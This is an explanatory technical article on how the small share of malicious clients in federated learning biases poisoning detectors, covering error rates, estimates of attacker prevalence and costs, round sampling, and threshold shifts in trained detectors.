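# How a small share of malicious clients biases poisoning detectors in federated learning, and how to correct it

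## Poisoning detectors in federated learning and the imbalance they face

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with the people or organisations that hold it. Each participant, or client, such as a phone, hospital or bank, computes a change to the model from its own data and sends only that change to a central server, which combines the changes it receives. Google trains next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard this way, and the Chinese bank WeBank uses the method to predict credit risk. Because the server never inspects the data, a client can send a change meant to do harm. Researchers have therefore built poisoning detectors, which the server uses to label each client malicious or benign. Malicious clients are usually few compared with benign ones. This client imbalance affects how a detector learns, how it groups clients and where its threshold should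 be set.

### One round of training

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method and gave it its name. Training runs in rounds. The server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current model, a long list of parameters $w_t$. Each selected client $k$ trains that model on its own $n_k$ examples, usually for a few passes, and arrives at a version of its own, $w^k_{t+1}$. The difference between the two is the client update. The server averages the updates, giving more weight to clients with more data, and adds the result to the model:

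$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\left(w^k_{t+1} - w_t\right)$$

Here $n$ is the total number of examples the selected clients hold. The server sends out the new model at the start of the next round.

*Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025), a review of 50 published defences, distinguishes "cross-silo" systems, in which up to about 100 companies or hospitals all take part in every round, from "cross-device" systems, in which the server draws a tiny sample from thousands or even billions of phones and similar devices. In one of the paper's experiments, the server drew 50 clients per round from 342,477 users of the website Stack Overflow. If 1% of such a population were malicious, a round would usually contain one malicious client or none, so a malicious fraction is hard to interpret without knowing whether it refers to the population or to a single round. Sampling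 also rules out some detectors, such as those that compare a client with its own recent history, because the server seldom selects the same phone twice.

### Poisoning and its detection

Poisoning means corrupting the shared model through harmful training data or updates. *FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022), a method for repairing a model after an attack, assumes an attacker who injects fake clients or takes over genuine ones. Such a client can tamper with its training data and then follow the protocol, or skip training and construct its update directly.

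An untargeted attack lowers the model's accuracy on all kinds of inputs. A backdoor makes the model err only on inputs the attacker has chosen, such as images that carry a small pattern called a trigger. In one test by Cao and colleagues on handwritten digits, 40 malicious clients planted a backdoor that worked on every triggered input. An operator who watches overall accuracy will probably notice a successful untargeted attack eventually, but may never notice a backdoor, because the attacker designs it to leave all other predictions unchanged.

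Some defences limit the damage without identifying malicious clients. The coordinate-wise median, for example, replaces the average of each parameter with its median, so a few extreme values have little effect. A detector labels individual clients, which Cao and colleagues call "essentially a binary classification problem". The server computes features from a client's update, such as its length, its direction or its distance from the other updates, sometimes over several rounds. It turns those features into a score and flags the client if the score exceeds a threshold. If the detector uses several features directly, a boundary between two regions replaces the threshold.

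Some detectors are classifiers that the server trains on labelled updates. Real attacks seldom come with labels, so the server creates its own labelled examples. In *Enhancing Robustness in Federated Learning by Supervised Anomaly Detection*, Quan, Lee and colleagues gave the server 5% of the original training data, which it used to produce benign updates and, after inserting triggers, malicious ones. A small neural network then learned to separate the two. With 20 attackers among 100 clients and a trigger that was not used in training, the area under the network's ROC curve (the probability that a random malicious client scores higher than a random benign one) was between 0.96 and 1.00. In *Sibai*, Götz, Krauß and Dmitrienko (2025) trained a pair of twin networks to compare two models, followed by a smaller network that outputs the probability that one of them is malicious. Each training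 federation had 11 benign and 9 malicious models before attacks too weak to matter were removed (*Supplementary Material for Sibai*, 2025), a nearly even split that is unlikely in a real federation.

Clustering detectors need no labelled examples. They group the current round's updates by similarity and then decide which group to trust. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a benchmark of 17 defences, describe two that keep the majority group. Auror clusters a selection of the updates' most informative parameters, while SignGuard clusters statistics on how many parameters rise and fall. A third, FLAME, groups updates by the angles between them, then limits the updates' length and adds noise. All three assume that benign clients form a majority, expressed as $2f + 1 < n$, where $f$ of the $n$ clients are malicious. This condition rules out too many attackers, but it doesn't guarantee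 that the algorithm will find a very small group of them.

Anomaly detectors score each update by how far it is from a reference, and compare the score with a threshold. The simplest reference is the average of all updates. *GShield* (2025) instead builds a statistical model of benign updates in the early rounds and checks later updates against it, which presumably works only if those early rounds yield a clean baseline. The detector in *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning* (2020) compresses updates into a few dimensions where abnormal ones can be distinguished from normal ones, and needs no malicious examples beforehand.

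Real detectors combine these methods. FLDetector, one of the defences that Khan and colleagues re-examined, predicts each client's next update from stored history and gives the client an anomaly score based on the distance between the predicted and actual updates over recent rounds. It then sets the threshold by clustering the scores with k-means, an algorithm that divides points into a set number of groups around central points, and treats the group with the higher average score as malicious.

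### Counting errors when few clients are malicious

Take a federation of 1,000 clients, 10 of them malicious, and an imaginary detector with these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Malicious | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Benign | 99 | 891 | 990 |
| Total | 107 | 893 | 1,000 |

The miss rate is the share of malicious clients the detector does not flag, here 2 of 10, or 20%. Recall is one minus the miss rate, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of benign clients the detector flags, here 99 of 990, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged clients that are malicious, here only 8 of 107, or about 7.5%.

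The detector labels 899 of the 1,000 clients correctly, an accuracy of 89.9%. A detector that flags nobody misses all ten malicious clients but labels all 990 benign ones correctly. Its accuracy is 99%, about nine percentage points higher than the working detector's. Training or tuning a detector for accuracy at this malicious fraction therefore rewards it for flagging nobody.

The miss rate and the false-alarm rate each describe one class of client, so changing the malicious fraction does not by itself alter them, but it does change precision. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 clients were malicious, the 20% that Khan and colleagues describe as a common benchmark setting. With the same two rates, the detector would flag 160 malicious clients and 80 benign ones, so its precision would be 67%.

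The more common terms "false positive" and "false negative" can have opposite meanings in different papers. Quan and colleagues count a malicious update as a positive, so their false positive is an honest client that the server rejects. Khandpur Singh, Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning on non-i.i.d. data*, count a client as positive when the server accepts its update, so their false positive is an attacker whose update the server accepts. A reader who compares the two papers' rates without noticing this difference will get the comparison backwards.

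### Client imbalance and label imbalance

Most work on "class imbalance in federated learning" concerns unequal numbers of examples per class in the clients' own data, not the small share of malicious clients that a poisoning detector faces. Hospitals, for instance, see far more patients with common diseases than with rare ones. *Addressing Class Imbalance in Federated Learning* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) defines a client's local imbalance as the size of its largest class divided by the size of its smallest. A phone with 90 pictures of cats and 10 of dogs has a local imbalance of 9. Global imbalance is the same ratio after adding up the examples of all clients, and it can differ from local imbalance because a class that dominates on one device may be rare overall.

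The remedy estimates the mix of classes from changes in the shared model, then switches training to a loss function that counteracts the imbalance. This improves the shared model's predictions on rare classes but does not change a poisoning detector's threshold. The detector classifies clients, so the imbalance it faces depends on how many of them are malicious. The label mix does not determine that number, and a federation with perfectly even labels can still have ten attackers among a thousand clients.

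Label imbalance still affects the detector indirectly, because clients with different mixes of labels send different updates even when all of them are honest.

### Why an honest client can look malicious

Client data are IID (independent and identically distributed) if each client's examples look like a random sample of everyone's data. Real data are usually non-IID, meaning their distribution differs from client to client, because people type different words and photograph different things. McMahan and colleagues note that a client's loss, the measure of error that training reduces, equals on average the loss over everyone's data when the data are IID, but can be an arbitrarily bad approximation to it when they are not. An honest client that reduces its own loss may therefore push the shared model in an unusual direction.

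Khandpur Singh and colleagues use a definition that measures the difference by a distance:

$$\lVert \nabla f_u(\theta) - \nabla f(\theta) \rVert \le \delta$$

The left side compares the gradient that client $u$ computes from its own data with the gradient of the global model. A gradient is the direction and rate at which the loss changes with the parameters $\theta$. With a larger bound $\delta$, honest clients' gradients can differ more from the global gradient. A detector that flags updates far from the average applies a threshold to nearly the same quantity, so heterogeneous data and poisoning both raise its score.

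In one experiment, they divided a census data set on income among 50 clients. Thirty held records of non-black people only, nineteen held records of black people, and one was a malicious client that relabelled low-income black people as high earners. The attacker made up 2% of the federation, and honest clients whose data differed from the majority's made up 38%. Rejecting those honest clients would be unfair to the people they represent and would prevent the shared model from learning from their data.

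Two of the remedies that Khandpur Singh and colleagues propose check whether unusual updates resemble one another. If several do, the server treats them as coming from a minority group and keeps them; it discards updates that stand alone. FoolsGold, one of the defences in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, relies on nearly the opposite assumption, that attackers working together send similar updates while honest clients with non-IID data send varied ones. Each assumption is reasonable for the attacker its designers had in mind, but the two conflict when a small group of unusual updates are very similar. The remedies would treat that group as a minority, whereas FoolsGold would treat it as a coordinated attack. The income experiment had only one attacker, so it could not test this conflict.

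Published tests may understate this problem, because about half of the defences that Khan and colleagues reviewed were tested on IID data, where defending is easier. Privacy protection can make the problem worse. *Privacy, Robustness, and Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Intrusion Detection* (2026) reports that adding noise for privacy while also filtering outlying updates disproportionately harms the shared model's ability to recognise rare kinds of network attack. Its working hypothesis is that the noise scatters the updates while the filter weakens the unusual ones. These rare attacks are a class in the clients' data, so the loss falls on honest clients with uncommon data.

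### Which way a detector errs

In this setting, a detector biased toward the majority class labels doubtful clients benign. If 10 of 1,000 clients are malicious, a client whose features are equally typical of both classes is 99 times as likely to be benign as malicious. A detector that minimises its total number of errors will label that client benign, which is the right choice if missing a malicious client is no worse than flagging a benign one. Training a classifier on few malicious examples can shift its decision boundary further, so that it labels even more clients benign.

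Clustering can produce the reverse error, flagging benign clients as malicious. K-means tends to form clusters of similar size (the "uniform effect"), so when attackers are few it may split the benign clients in two and flag one group. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, write that existing detectors often flag many benign clients. One variant of their own detector, SafeFL, has the same problem because the server accepts only clients whose models have a below-median loss on a synthetic data set. At least half of the clients therefore fail, however few are malicious. In the federation of 1,000 clients with 10 attackers, the rule would flag at least 490 honest clients, and its precision could not exceed 2%. Lowering the threshold may be the right fix for a trained classifier that misses attackers, but under the median rule it would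 only make the server reject more honest clients.

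## Estimating how many clients are malicious and what a missed one costs

The example of 10 attackers among 1,000 clients assumed that 1% of clients were malicious. An operator seldom knows the real figure, because a server that could count the attackers could also remove them. The operator has to estimate it from what an attacker could afford and how easily new clients can join the federation.

### What an attacker can afford

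Published experiments are a poor guide to how many clients are malicious in practice. Dou and colleagues make 30% of clients malicious by default, Cao and colleagues make it 20%, and Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights*, test 10% to 40%. These shares are useful for stress-testing a defence, but they imply enormous attackers. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021), in *Back to the Drawing Board*, note that Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million phones. They argue that a realistic attacker controls at most 0.1% of clients when tampering only with training data, and at most 0.01% when constructing updates directly, which requires breaking into each device.

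Their argument is mostly about money. A phone costs about $25, so buying enough phones to make up 0.01% of Gboard's clients would cost $2.5 million, and 25% would cost over $6 billion. The attacker must then gain full control of each phone's operating system. Renting or building a botnet, a network of hijacked devices, avoids buying phones, but the attacker has to hide it from anti-malware services and may need engineers to keep up with changes in the app. The attacker could also use the same access to make money more directly, through stolen logins or advertising fraud. An insider at the app's developer might reach a double-digit share, but could probably also control the server, which would make a detector there useless.

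These ceilings are informed opinion, which Shejwalkar and colleagues base on surveys and discussions among specialists, not on counts of real attackers. Two of the four authors worked at Google Research. *Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (Bi, Li and colleagues, 2024) sets higher ceilings. It treats up to 5% as practical for data poisoning and up to 1% for manipulated updates, which are 50 and 100 times as high, respectively.

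The ceilings also depend on the size of the federation, because the number of clients an attacker can control on a given budget doesn't grow with the total. Ten hijacked phones are 1% of a federation of 1,000 but 0.001% of a federation of a million.

Fake clients are far cheaper for an attacker than hijacked ones, because many can run on a single computer with software that imitates phones. *Fake or Compromised?* (Mozaffari, Choudhary and Houmansadr, 2024) divides earlier research into work on hijacked clients, usually under 1% of the total, and work on fake ones, usually over 10%. For a network of connected cameras or routers, it assumes that a hijacked device costs $1 and that one in a hundred already runs the target application. An attacker who needs 100 genuine participants must buy 10,000 devices for $10,000, while 100 fake participants cost $100.

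With $N$ genuine clients, $m$ compromised ones make up $m/N$ of the federation. Fake clients add to the total, so $m$ of them make up $m/(N+m)$. At these assumed prices, $1,000 buys the following shares:

| Genuine clients | 10 compromised clients | 1,000 fake clients |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 1% | 50% |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.1% |

An attacker can also combine fake clients with a few compromised devices, using data from those devices to make the fake clients more effective. Mozaffari and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with 1,000 clients and median aggregation. When 20% of clients were malicious, fake clients alone cut the model's accuracy to 32.8% for $251, and 200 compromised clients cut it to 10.6% for $20,000. A mixture with only five compromised clients cut it to 11.5% for $500. So where fake clients can register,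 the high price of hijacking a phone does little to limit the attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues leave this case out because they assume that production systems already block Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many. They argue that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should fix that problem before deploying federated learning.

If an app has millions of users and verifies their devices, a reasonable working range for the share of malicious clients is 0.01% to 0.1%, with 1% as a stress test. If anyone can register, the range should run from about 1% to well above 10%. In a consortium of 20 hospitals, the share is either zero or at least 5%, since each member is 5% of the total. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider manipulated updates unlikely in such consortia, because members are bound by contract and have professionals maintain their software.

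A detector's own output can narrow the range only if the operator knows its false-alarm rate very precisely. If the detector flags a share $q$ of all clients, with recall $R$ and false-alarm rate $F$, then the malicious fraction $\rho$ is

$$\rho = \frac{q - F}{R - F}$$

The imaginary detector in the previous section had a recall of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, and it flagged 10.7% of clients. With these figures, the formula correctly estimates that 1% of clients are malicious. If the operator assumed a false-alarm rate of 9%, the estimate would be 2.4%, and if they assumed 10.7%, it would be zero. The formula is general classification arithmetic, not a result from client updates, and non-IID data make the false-alarm rate especially hard to estimate.

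### How many attackers appear in one round

A detector that works round by round meets only the clients the server has sampled. If $M$ of $N$ clients are malicious and the server draws $C$ of them at random, the number of attackers $X$ in the round follows the hypergeometric distribution:

$$P(X = k) = \frac{\binom{M}{k}\binom{N-M}{C-k}}{\binom{N}{C}}$$

When $C$ is much smaller than $N$, the simpler binomial distribution gives almost the same probabilities, and the chance of a round without attackers is about $(1-\rho)^C$.

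With 1% malicious and 20 clients sampled, the chance that a round contains no attackers is $0.99^{20}$, or about 82%. (The exact figure for 10 attackers among 1,000 clients is 81.6%.) About 16.5% of rounds contain one attacker and 1.7% contain two or more. The malicious fraction in a round is therefore usually zero, sometimes 5% and occasionally 10%, but never the population's 1%. A detector that flags at least one client in every round would flag only honest clients in about four rounds out of five.

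| Malicious fraction in the population | Clients per round | Average attackers per round | Rounds without an attacker |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.01% | 50 | 0.005 | 99.5% |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 0.5 | 60.7% |
| 0.1% | 50 | 0.05 | 95.1% |
| 1% | 20 | 0.2 | 81.8% |
| 1% | 50 | 0.5 | 60.5% |
| 20% | 20 | 4 | 1.2% |

The rows with 50 and 5,000 clients show how much the size of the round matters. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute much of the robustness of large federations to sampling, because many rounds contain no attacker, but they note that production rounds can include up to 5,000 clients. At that size, even if only 0.01% of clients are malicious, about two rounds in five include an attacker, although each attacker then sends only one of 5,000 updates.

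When the malicious fraction is high, this variation can also give attackers a majority in some rounds. *DROP* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the ratio of malicious to benign clients changes from round to round even when the population's ratio is fixed. If 20% of clients are malicious and the server samples 20 clients per round, about 96% of rounds contain between one and seven attackers, a range of 5% to 35%. If 40% are malicious, the binomial distribution gives attackers a majority in about 13% of rounds, and a detector that treats the larger group as benign will then accept the attackers. Some experiments remove this variation. According to *DROP*, the evaluation of FLIP, an earlier defence, used exactly four attackers and six benign clients in every round. *DROP*'s own defence keeps a penalty score for each client across rounds, so that a single round with many attackers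 matters less.

### How much accuracy a few attackers cost

If attackers are this rare, missing some of them may not matter much. Parsa and colleagues, whose method learns how much weight to give each client, argue that when the malicious fraction is low, a few mistakes can noticeably worsen their method's detection scores but have limited practical effect. The lowest fraction they tested was 10%, or 20 of 200 clients, so their results do not directly cover the range that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

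Bi and colleagues tested smaller fractions on a filter for spam text messages and a detector of Android malware. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the spam filter lost when the server simply averaged the updates. In the middle column, malicious clients reversed the labels of all their training examples. In the right-hand column, they manipulated their updates directly while keeping them close to benign ones.

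| Malicious fraction | Loss from reversed labels | Loss from manipulated updates |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 0.08 | 1.52 |
| 5% | 0.14 | 1.77 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 1.75 |
| 20% | 9.68 | 1.80 |
| 30% | 41.83 | 1.97 |
| 40% | 98.58 | 2.01 |

The middle column supports the objection. When up to 10% of clients are malicious, missing every attacker loses less than a third of a point, and serious damage begins only at 20%. In the right-hand column, however, attackers at 1% already do three quarters of the damage they do at 40%, so a detector that caught most of them but left a few would recover little. That damage is small in absolute terms, though it grew to as much as 2.87 points with 1% malicious clients when the clients' mixes of labels differed. A more robust aggregation rule, which discards the extreme values of each parameter before averaging, reduced one such loss from 1.31 points to 0.14.

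The damage also depends on the task. *FedGT (2023)* reports that five clients with reversed labels had only a modest effect on a model that reads handwritten digits. On CIFAR-10, an attack with the same number of clients succeeded nearly 40% of the time without a defence.

Researchers disagree about how vulnerable plain averaging is at still lower fractions. Mozaffari and colleagues leave it out of their results because they say a single malicious client can destroy the model. Shejwalkar and colleagues call this belief incorrect for large production systems. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, data poisoning by 0.1% of clients lowered accuracy from 86.6% to 85.1%, and manipulated updates from 0.01% lowered it to 82.9%. Manipulated updates from 0.01% of clients lowered accuracy more, by nine points, on a set of shopping records. For a set of handwritten characters, their paper reports a loss of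 ten points in its introduction but about two in its results section.

Part of the disagreement probably arises because Shejwalkar and colleagues measure damage by the highest accuracy the model reaches in any round. With 0.01% of clients malicious and 50 clients per round, the first attacker appears after about 200 rounds on average, by which time the model may have learned most of what it can. Shejwalkar and colleagues also write that, under plain averaging, one selected attacker who manipulates its update prevents any further learning. So one attacker can ruin the current model, but a server that has kept a good earlier version may still lose little accuracy. Limiting the length of each update reduces the danger further. With that rule or either of two more elaborate ones, attacks by up to 1% of clients lower accuracy by less than one point in most settings.

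### Why a backdoor changes the answer

All these figures measure overall accuracy, which a backdoor is meant to leave unchanged. Bi and colleagues and Shejwalkar and colleagues studied only untargeted attacks. Parsa and colleagues included a backdoor but reported its effect on test accuracy, which does not measure how often the trigger worked.

Syros and colleagues trained a model on CIFAR-10 with 20% of clients malicious and a data poisoning rate of 1.25%. They found ten ordinary combinations of training settings in which the backdoor attack succeeded without spoiling the model. Accuracy on normal images was between 83% and 89%, and the backdoor worked on 86% to 97% of the images it targeted.

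This shows that a few poisoned examples can be enough, but not that a few clients are, because a fifth of the clients took part in the attack. Zhang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis*, write that a single compromised client can poison the shared model, but they give this as the reason for their work, not as a measured result. The claim is plausible because an attacker can enlarge an update to make up for the dilution from averaging, and honest clients' data rarely contain the trigger, so their training does little to remove the backdoor. Capping the length of updates limits how much an attacker can enlarge one. Without measurements with 1% or fewer of clients malicious, under the aggregation rule the server uses, an operator should treat the harm from one missed backdoor client as uncertain and possibly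 large.

The harm from a missed client may also last. Neurotoxin, one of the attacks Syros and colleagues tested, concentrates on parameters that normal training seldom changes, so the backdoor can survive after the attacker has left. Missing a malicious client in a single round can therefore affect the finished model.

### Repairing the model when the detector has missed some attackers

An operator who finds attackers late can remove them and retrain the model. FedRecover, a method from Cao and colleagues, reduces the work for clients by using stored history to estimate most updates from the remaining clients, instead of asking them to compute the updates again. In one case with 40 malicious clients, it saved clients 88% of the work on average. To see how detection errors affect the repair, Cao and colleagues varied the miss rate and the false-alarm rate from 0 to 50%, with 20% of clients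 malicious. Missed attackers kept attacking whenever the server asked them for an update.

The repaired models were about as accurate as models retrained from scratch, except that under plain averaging, FedRecover did worse once the detector missed 40% or more of the attackers. With 20 attackers among 100 clients, a 40% miss rate and no false alarms leave eight attackers among 88 clients, or about 9%. If only 1% of clients were malicious at the start, even a 50% miss rate would leave only about 0.5%.

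The models retrained from scratch had the same detection errors, so the comparison shows only that FedRecover adds little to the harm done by missed attackers. It does not show that missing them is harmless. A separate test with a backdoor on handwritten digits measures that harm more directly. The missed attackers enlarged their updates to make up for those the server had removed, yet the backdoor's success rate stayed low. The server used a rule that discards extreme values, so the result may not hold for plain averaging.

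### Weighing a miss against a false alarm

A false alarm excludes an honest client's data from training, and the harm depends on the federation. Permanently excluding one of 20 hospitals does much more harm than ignoring one update from one phone among millions. The operator should count the harm from missed attackers and false alarms over the same period, either one round or the whole of training. If the server bans the clients it flags, comparing a permanent backdoor with a single lost update understates the harm of a false alarm.

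Let $c_m$ be the cost of a miss and $c_f$ the cost of a false alarm. Only their ratio matters for choosing between detectors. In the earlier example, the detector missed 2 of 10 attackers and flagged 99 honest clients, while a detector that flags nobody misses all 10. The first is the better choice if

$$2c_m + 99c_f < 10c_m, \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{c_m}{c_f} > \frac{99}{8} \approx 12.4$$

For untargeted data poisoning under a robust aggregation rule, a miss may well do less harm than 12 false alarms, in which case flagging nobody would be better. For a backdoor in a malware detector, a miss could do far more harm relative to a false alarm.

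The break-even ratio depends heavily on the malicious fraction. With the same miss and false-alarm rates, the ratio is 0.5 when 20% of clients are malicious, about 125 at 0.1% and about 1,250 at 0.01%. An operator therefore needs a range for the cost ratio and a range for the malicious fraction, both in the population and in a round. If a detector is worth running at one end of those ranges but not at the other, its false-alarm rate is too high for that federation.

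## How a shortage of malicious examples shifts a trained detector's boundary

The break-even ratios above assume fixed miss and false-alarm rates. In a detector that learns from labelled updates, both rates depend on how many of the training examples were malicious. If few were, training moves the boundary away from the benign clients and into the region where malicious ones fall, so the detector raises fewer false alarms but misses more attackers.

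### The shift for a single score

Suppose the server gives each client one score. Benign scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written $N(0,1)$, and malicious scores follow $N(d,1)$. The number $d$ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. A share $p$ of the clients is malicious, and the server flags every client that scores above $t$. The expected share of clients with a wrong label is

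$$E(t) = p\,\Phi(t-d) + (1-p)\,[1-\Phi(t)]$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $x$. The part with $p$ counts missed attackers, and the part with $1-p$ counts false alarms. Raising $t$ slightly adds misses at the rate $p\,\varphi(t-d)$ and removes false alarms at the rate $(1-p)\,\varphi(t)$, where $\varphi$ is the height of the bell curve. The total is lowest where these two rates are equal:

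$$\frac{\varphi(t-d)}{\varphi(t)} = e^{\,td - d^2/2} = \frac{1-p}{p}$$

Taking logarithms gives the threshold with the fewest errors:

$$t = \frac{d}{2} + \frac{1}{d}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

The midpoint between the two averages is $d/2$. The logarithm is zero when half the clients are malicious and grows as attackers become rarer. For $d = 2$, the formula gives these results:

| Malicious fraction | Threshold | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Errors per 1,000 clients | Errors if nobody is flagged |
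|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 1.00 | 16% | 16% | 159 | 500 |
| 10% | 2.10 | 54% | 1.8% | 70 | 100 |
| 1% | 3.30 | 90% | 0.05% | 9.5 | 10 |

When 1% of clients are malicious, the threshold is far above the average malicious score of 2, so the detector misses nine in ten attackers. It makes only 0.5 fewer errors per 1,000 clients than a detector that flags nobody. The scores separate the two classes equally well in all three rows. With the threshold at 1.00, the server would catch 84% of the attackers even in the 1% case, but it would also flag 157 of the 990 honest clients.

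These figures come from general classification theory, not from measurements on client updates. For a trained detector, $p$ is the malicious share of the training examples, which may differ from the share in the federation. A server operator who makes their own labelled examples therefore chooses $p$, perhaps without noticing.

### Three causes that need different repairs

Detection is a form of binary classification, so the reasons why ordinary classifiers do badly on rare classes should carry over. *A Survey on Class Imbalance in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists five such reasons, including training guided by overall accuracy, small samples, and overlap between the classes. The survey covers label imbalance in the clients' data, but the reasons apply to classifiers in general. Someone repairing a detector needs to separate these three causes, because a remedy for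 one may do nothing for the others.

The training objective counts all errors equally, and the shift in the table minimises their total. The shift is therefore a mistake only if a miss does more harm than a false alarm, or if the training set has a different malicious fraction from the federation. Collecting more data with the same malicious fraction does not help. With a million training examples, 1% of them malicious, the threshold would still be 3.30.

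Logistic regression, which estimates a probability instead of counting errors, arrives at the same place. For a client with score $s$, the logarithm of the odds that it is malicious is

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{malicious}\mid s)}{P(\text{benign}\mid s)} = d\,s - \frac{d^2}{2} + \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Flagging clients whose probability of being malicious exceeds one half gives the threshold above. The malicious fraction affects only the intercept, the part of the formula that does not depend on $s$, so the server can correct for a small fraction by moving the threshold back or giving malicious examples more weight in training.

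**A few examples give a poor estimate of malicious behaviour.** With ten malicious examples, the estimate of the average malicious score has a standard error of about 0.32. Suppose the true distance is 2 and 1% of clients are malicious. An estimate one standard error too low raises the miss rate from 90% to 94%, and an estimate one standard error too high lowers it to 87%. This effect is small compared with the shift itself, but this detector has only one quantity to learn.

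The problem grows with the number of features and the variety of attacks. Ten examples spread evenly over five kinds of attack give two of each, and a classifier may treat such isolated points as noise. If the detector has not learned to score an attack's traces highly, moving the threshold cannot correct this, and the server needs more malicious examples or more varied ones.

**The algorithm adds a bias of its own.** In logistic regression, this bias arises because the log-odds function is curved, so random errors in the estimated share of malicious examples do not cancel out. Gary King and Langche Zeng analysed the effect in 2001 for rare political events such as wars. In the simplest case, a model with only an intercept and $n$ training examples, the average error in the intercept is roughly

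$$\frac{p-\tfrac12}{n\,p\,(1-p)}$$

For small $p$, this is close to $-1/(2m)$, where $m$ is the number of malicious examples. The minus sign means the model underestimates how common attackers are. With ten malicious examples among 1,000, the error is about $-0.05$. At $d = 2$, that would raise the threshold by 0.025, whereas the imbalance raised it by 2.30. Correcting this bias will therefore change little for a detector with a handful of features and at least ten malicious examples.

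### When the detector has many features

The algorithm's own bias can be far larger when there are many features relative to the number of training examples. Lyu, Zhou and Zhong (2025) analysed this bias for logistic regression and support vector machines in *A statistical theory of overfitting for imbalanced classification*. A support vector machine places its boundary to maximise the margin, which is the distance to the nearest training examples on either side. Their model extends the single-score example to many features, with each class forming a round cloud of points around its own centre.

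With enough features, a flat boundary can separate the training examples perfectly even when the classes overlap. In one simulation with 10,000 examples, 4,000 features and 15% of the examples in the rare class, the classifier made no errors on the training data but made some on new data. Any shift in the boundary here cannot come from counting all errors equally, because there are no training errors to count.

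The boundary shifts because the machine fits noise. It tilts the boundary to suit accidental features of individual training examples, which moves examples that would have been on the wrong side of the boundary, or too close to it, out to the edge of the margin. The number of examples and features limits the total amount of tilting. Moving a few rare examples takes less tilting than moving many common ones, so more of the tilting goes to the rare class. In the simulation, training moved more than half of the rare examples in this way. It does not move new examples from the rare class, and many of them fall on the wrong side of the boundary.

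For new data, Lyu and colleagues derive error rates that separate two kinds of damage. In a detector's terms, with malicious clients as the rare class, they are

$$\text{miss rate} = \Phi(-\rho s - \beta_0), \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \Phi(-\rho s + \beta_0)$$

Here $s$ is half the distance between the two class centres. The number $\rho$ measures how well the detector's learned direction matches the best one, with 1 for a perfect match. The intercept $\beta_0$ is negative when malicious examples are the minority, so the detector misses more of them and raises fewer false alarms.

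In an invented example with $s = 2$, a perfect direction and no offset, the miss and false-alarm rates are both 2.3%. If scarce examples reduce $\rho$ to 0.5, both rise to 16%. If the intercept then shifts to $-1$, the miss rate rises to 50% and the false-alarm rate falls back to 2.3%. Resetting the threshold can undo the intercept shift, but both rates then return to 16% because the detector still measures clients along the wrong direction.

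The paper's simulations showed the same effect. With 100 examples and 200 features, the error on the rare class approached 100% as that class became rarer, while the error on the common class approached zero. Placing the boundary at its best position made the two errors equal. But the theory shows that, for a given ratio of examples to features, these equal errors increase as the rare class shrinks. Adjusting the threshold cannot remove this remaining error, because it comes from having too few examples.

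The same theory applies to the last layer of a neural classifier, which usually computes a weighted sum of features from the earlier layers. Lyu and colleagues froze two pretrained networks and trained only a final classifier on their features. One task used 555 photographs, 10% of them from the rare class, and the other used 6,377 film reviews, 2% of them negative. The training scores showed the same displacement as in the simulations, and test accuracy was lower for the rare class. Logistic regression trained by gradient descent also approaches the support vector machine's solution when the training data are separable, so switching between the two methods may not avoid the problem.

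This theory does not cover detectors that learn their features and final layer together, but experiments suggest that class imbalance harms them too. In an illustration by Zhang, Li and colleagues, accuracy on handwritten digits fell from about 97% with equal classes to 83% when the largest class was 10 to 20 times the size of the smallest. Because the imbalance was among ten digit labels, the result is weak evidence for the size of the effect in a poisoning detector.

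Imbalance also makes a classifier's predicted probabilities less reliable. In further simulations by Lyu and colleagues, the probabilities became more inflated as the rare class shrank, even when the boundary was in its best position. An output of 0.5 from such a detector does not mean the client is as likely to be malicious as benign.

A detector's designer has some choice over how many features represent each client update. A raw update can have millions of parameters, so a training set with ten malicious examples would have at least 100,000 parameters per malicious example. Many different boundaries could then fit the training set. Compressing each update to a few features, as several detectors do, should reduce both the error in the boundary's direction and the shift in its intercept, if the compression keeps the traces of an attack.

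### Why overlap makes the shift worse

The threshold formula divides the logarithm by the distance $d$ between the classes, so the same imbalance moves the threshold further when the classes are closer together. As a share of $d$, the shift is $\ln((1-p)/p)/d^2$, so doubling $d$ cuts that share to a quarter.

| Distance $d$ | Miss rate, 50% malicious | Miss rate, 1% malicious | False-alarm rate, 1% malicious |
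|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 31% | over 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| 2 | 16% | 90% | 0.05% |
| 3 | 6.7% | 51% | 0.12% |
| 4 | 2.3% | 20% | 0.08% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 5.7% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.01% |

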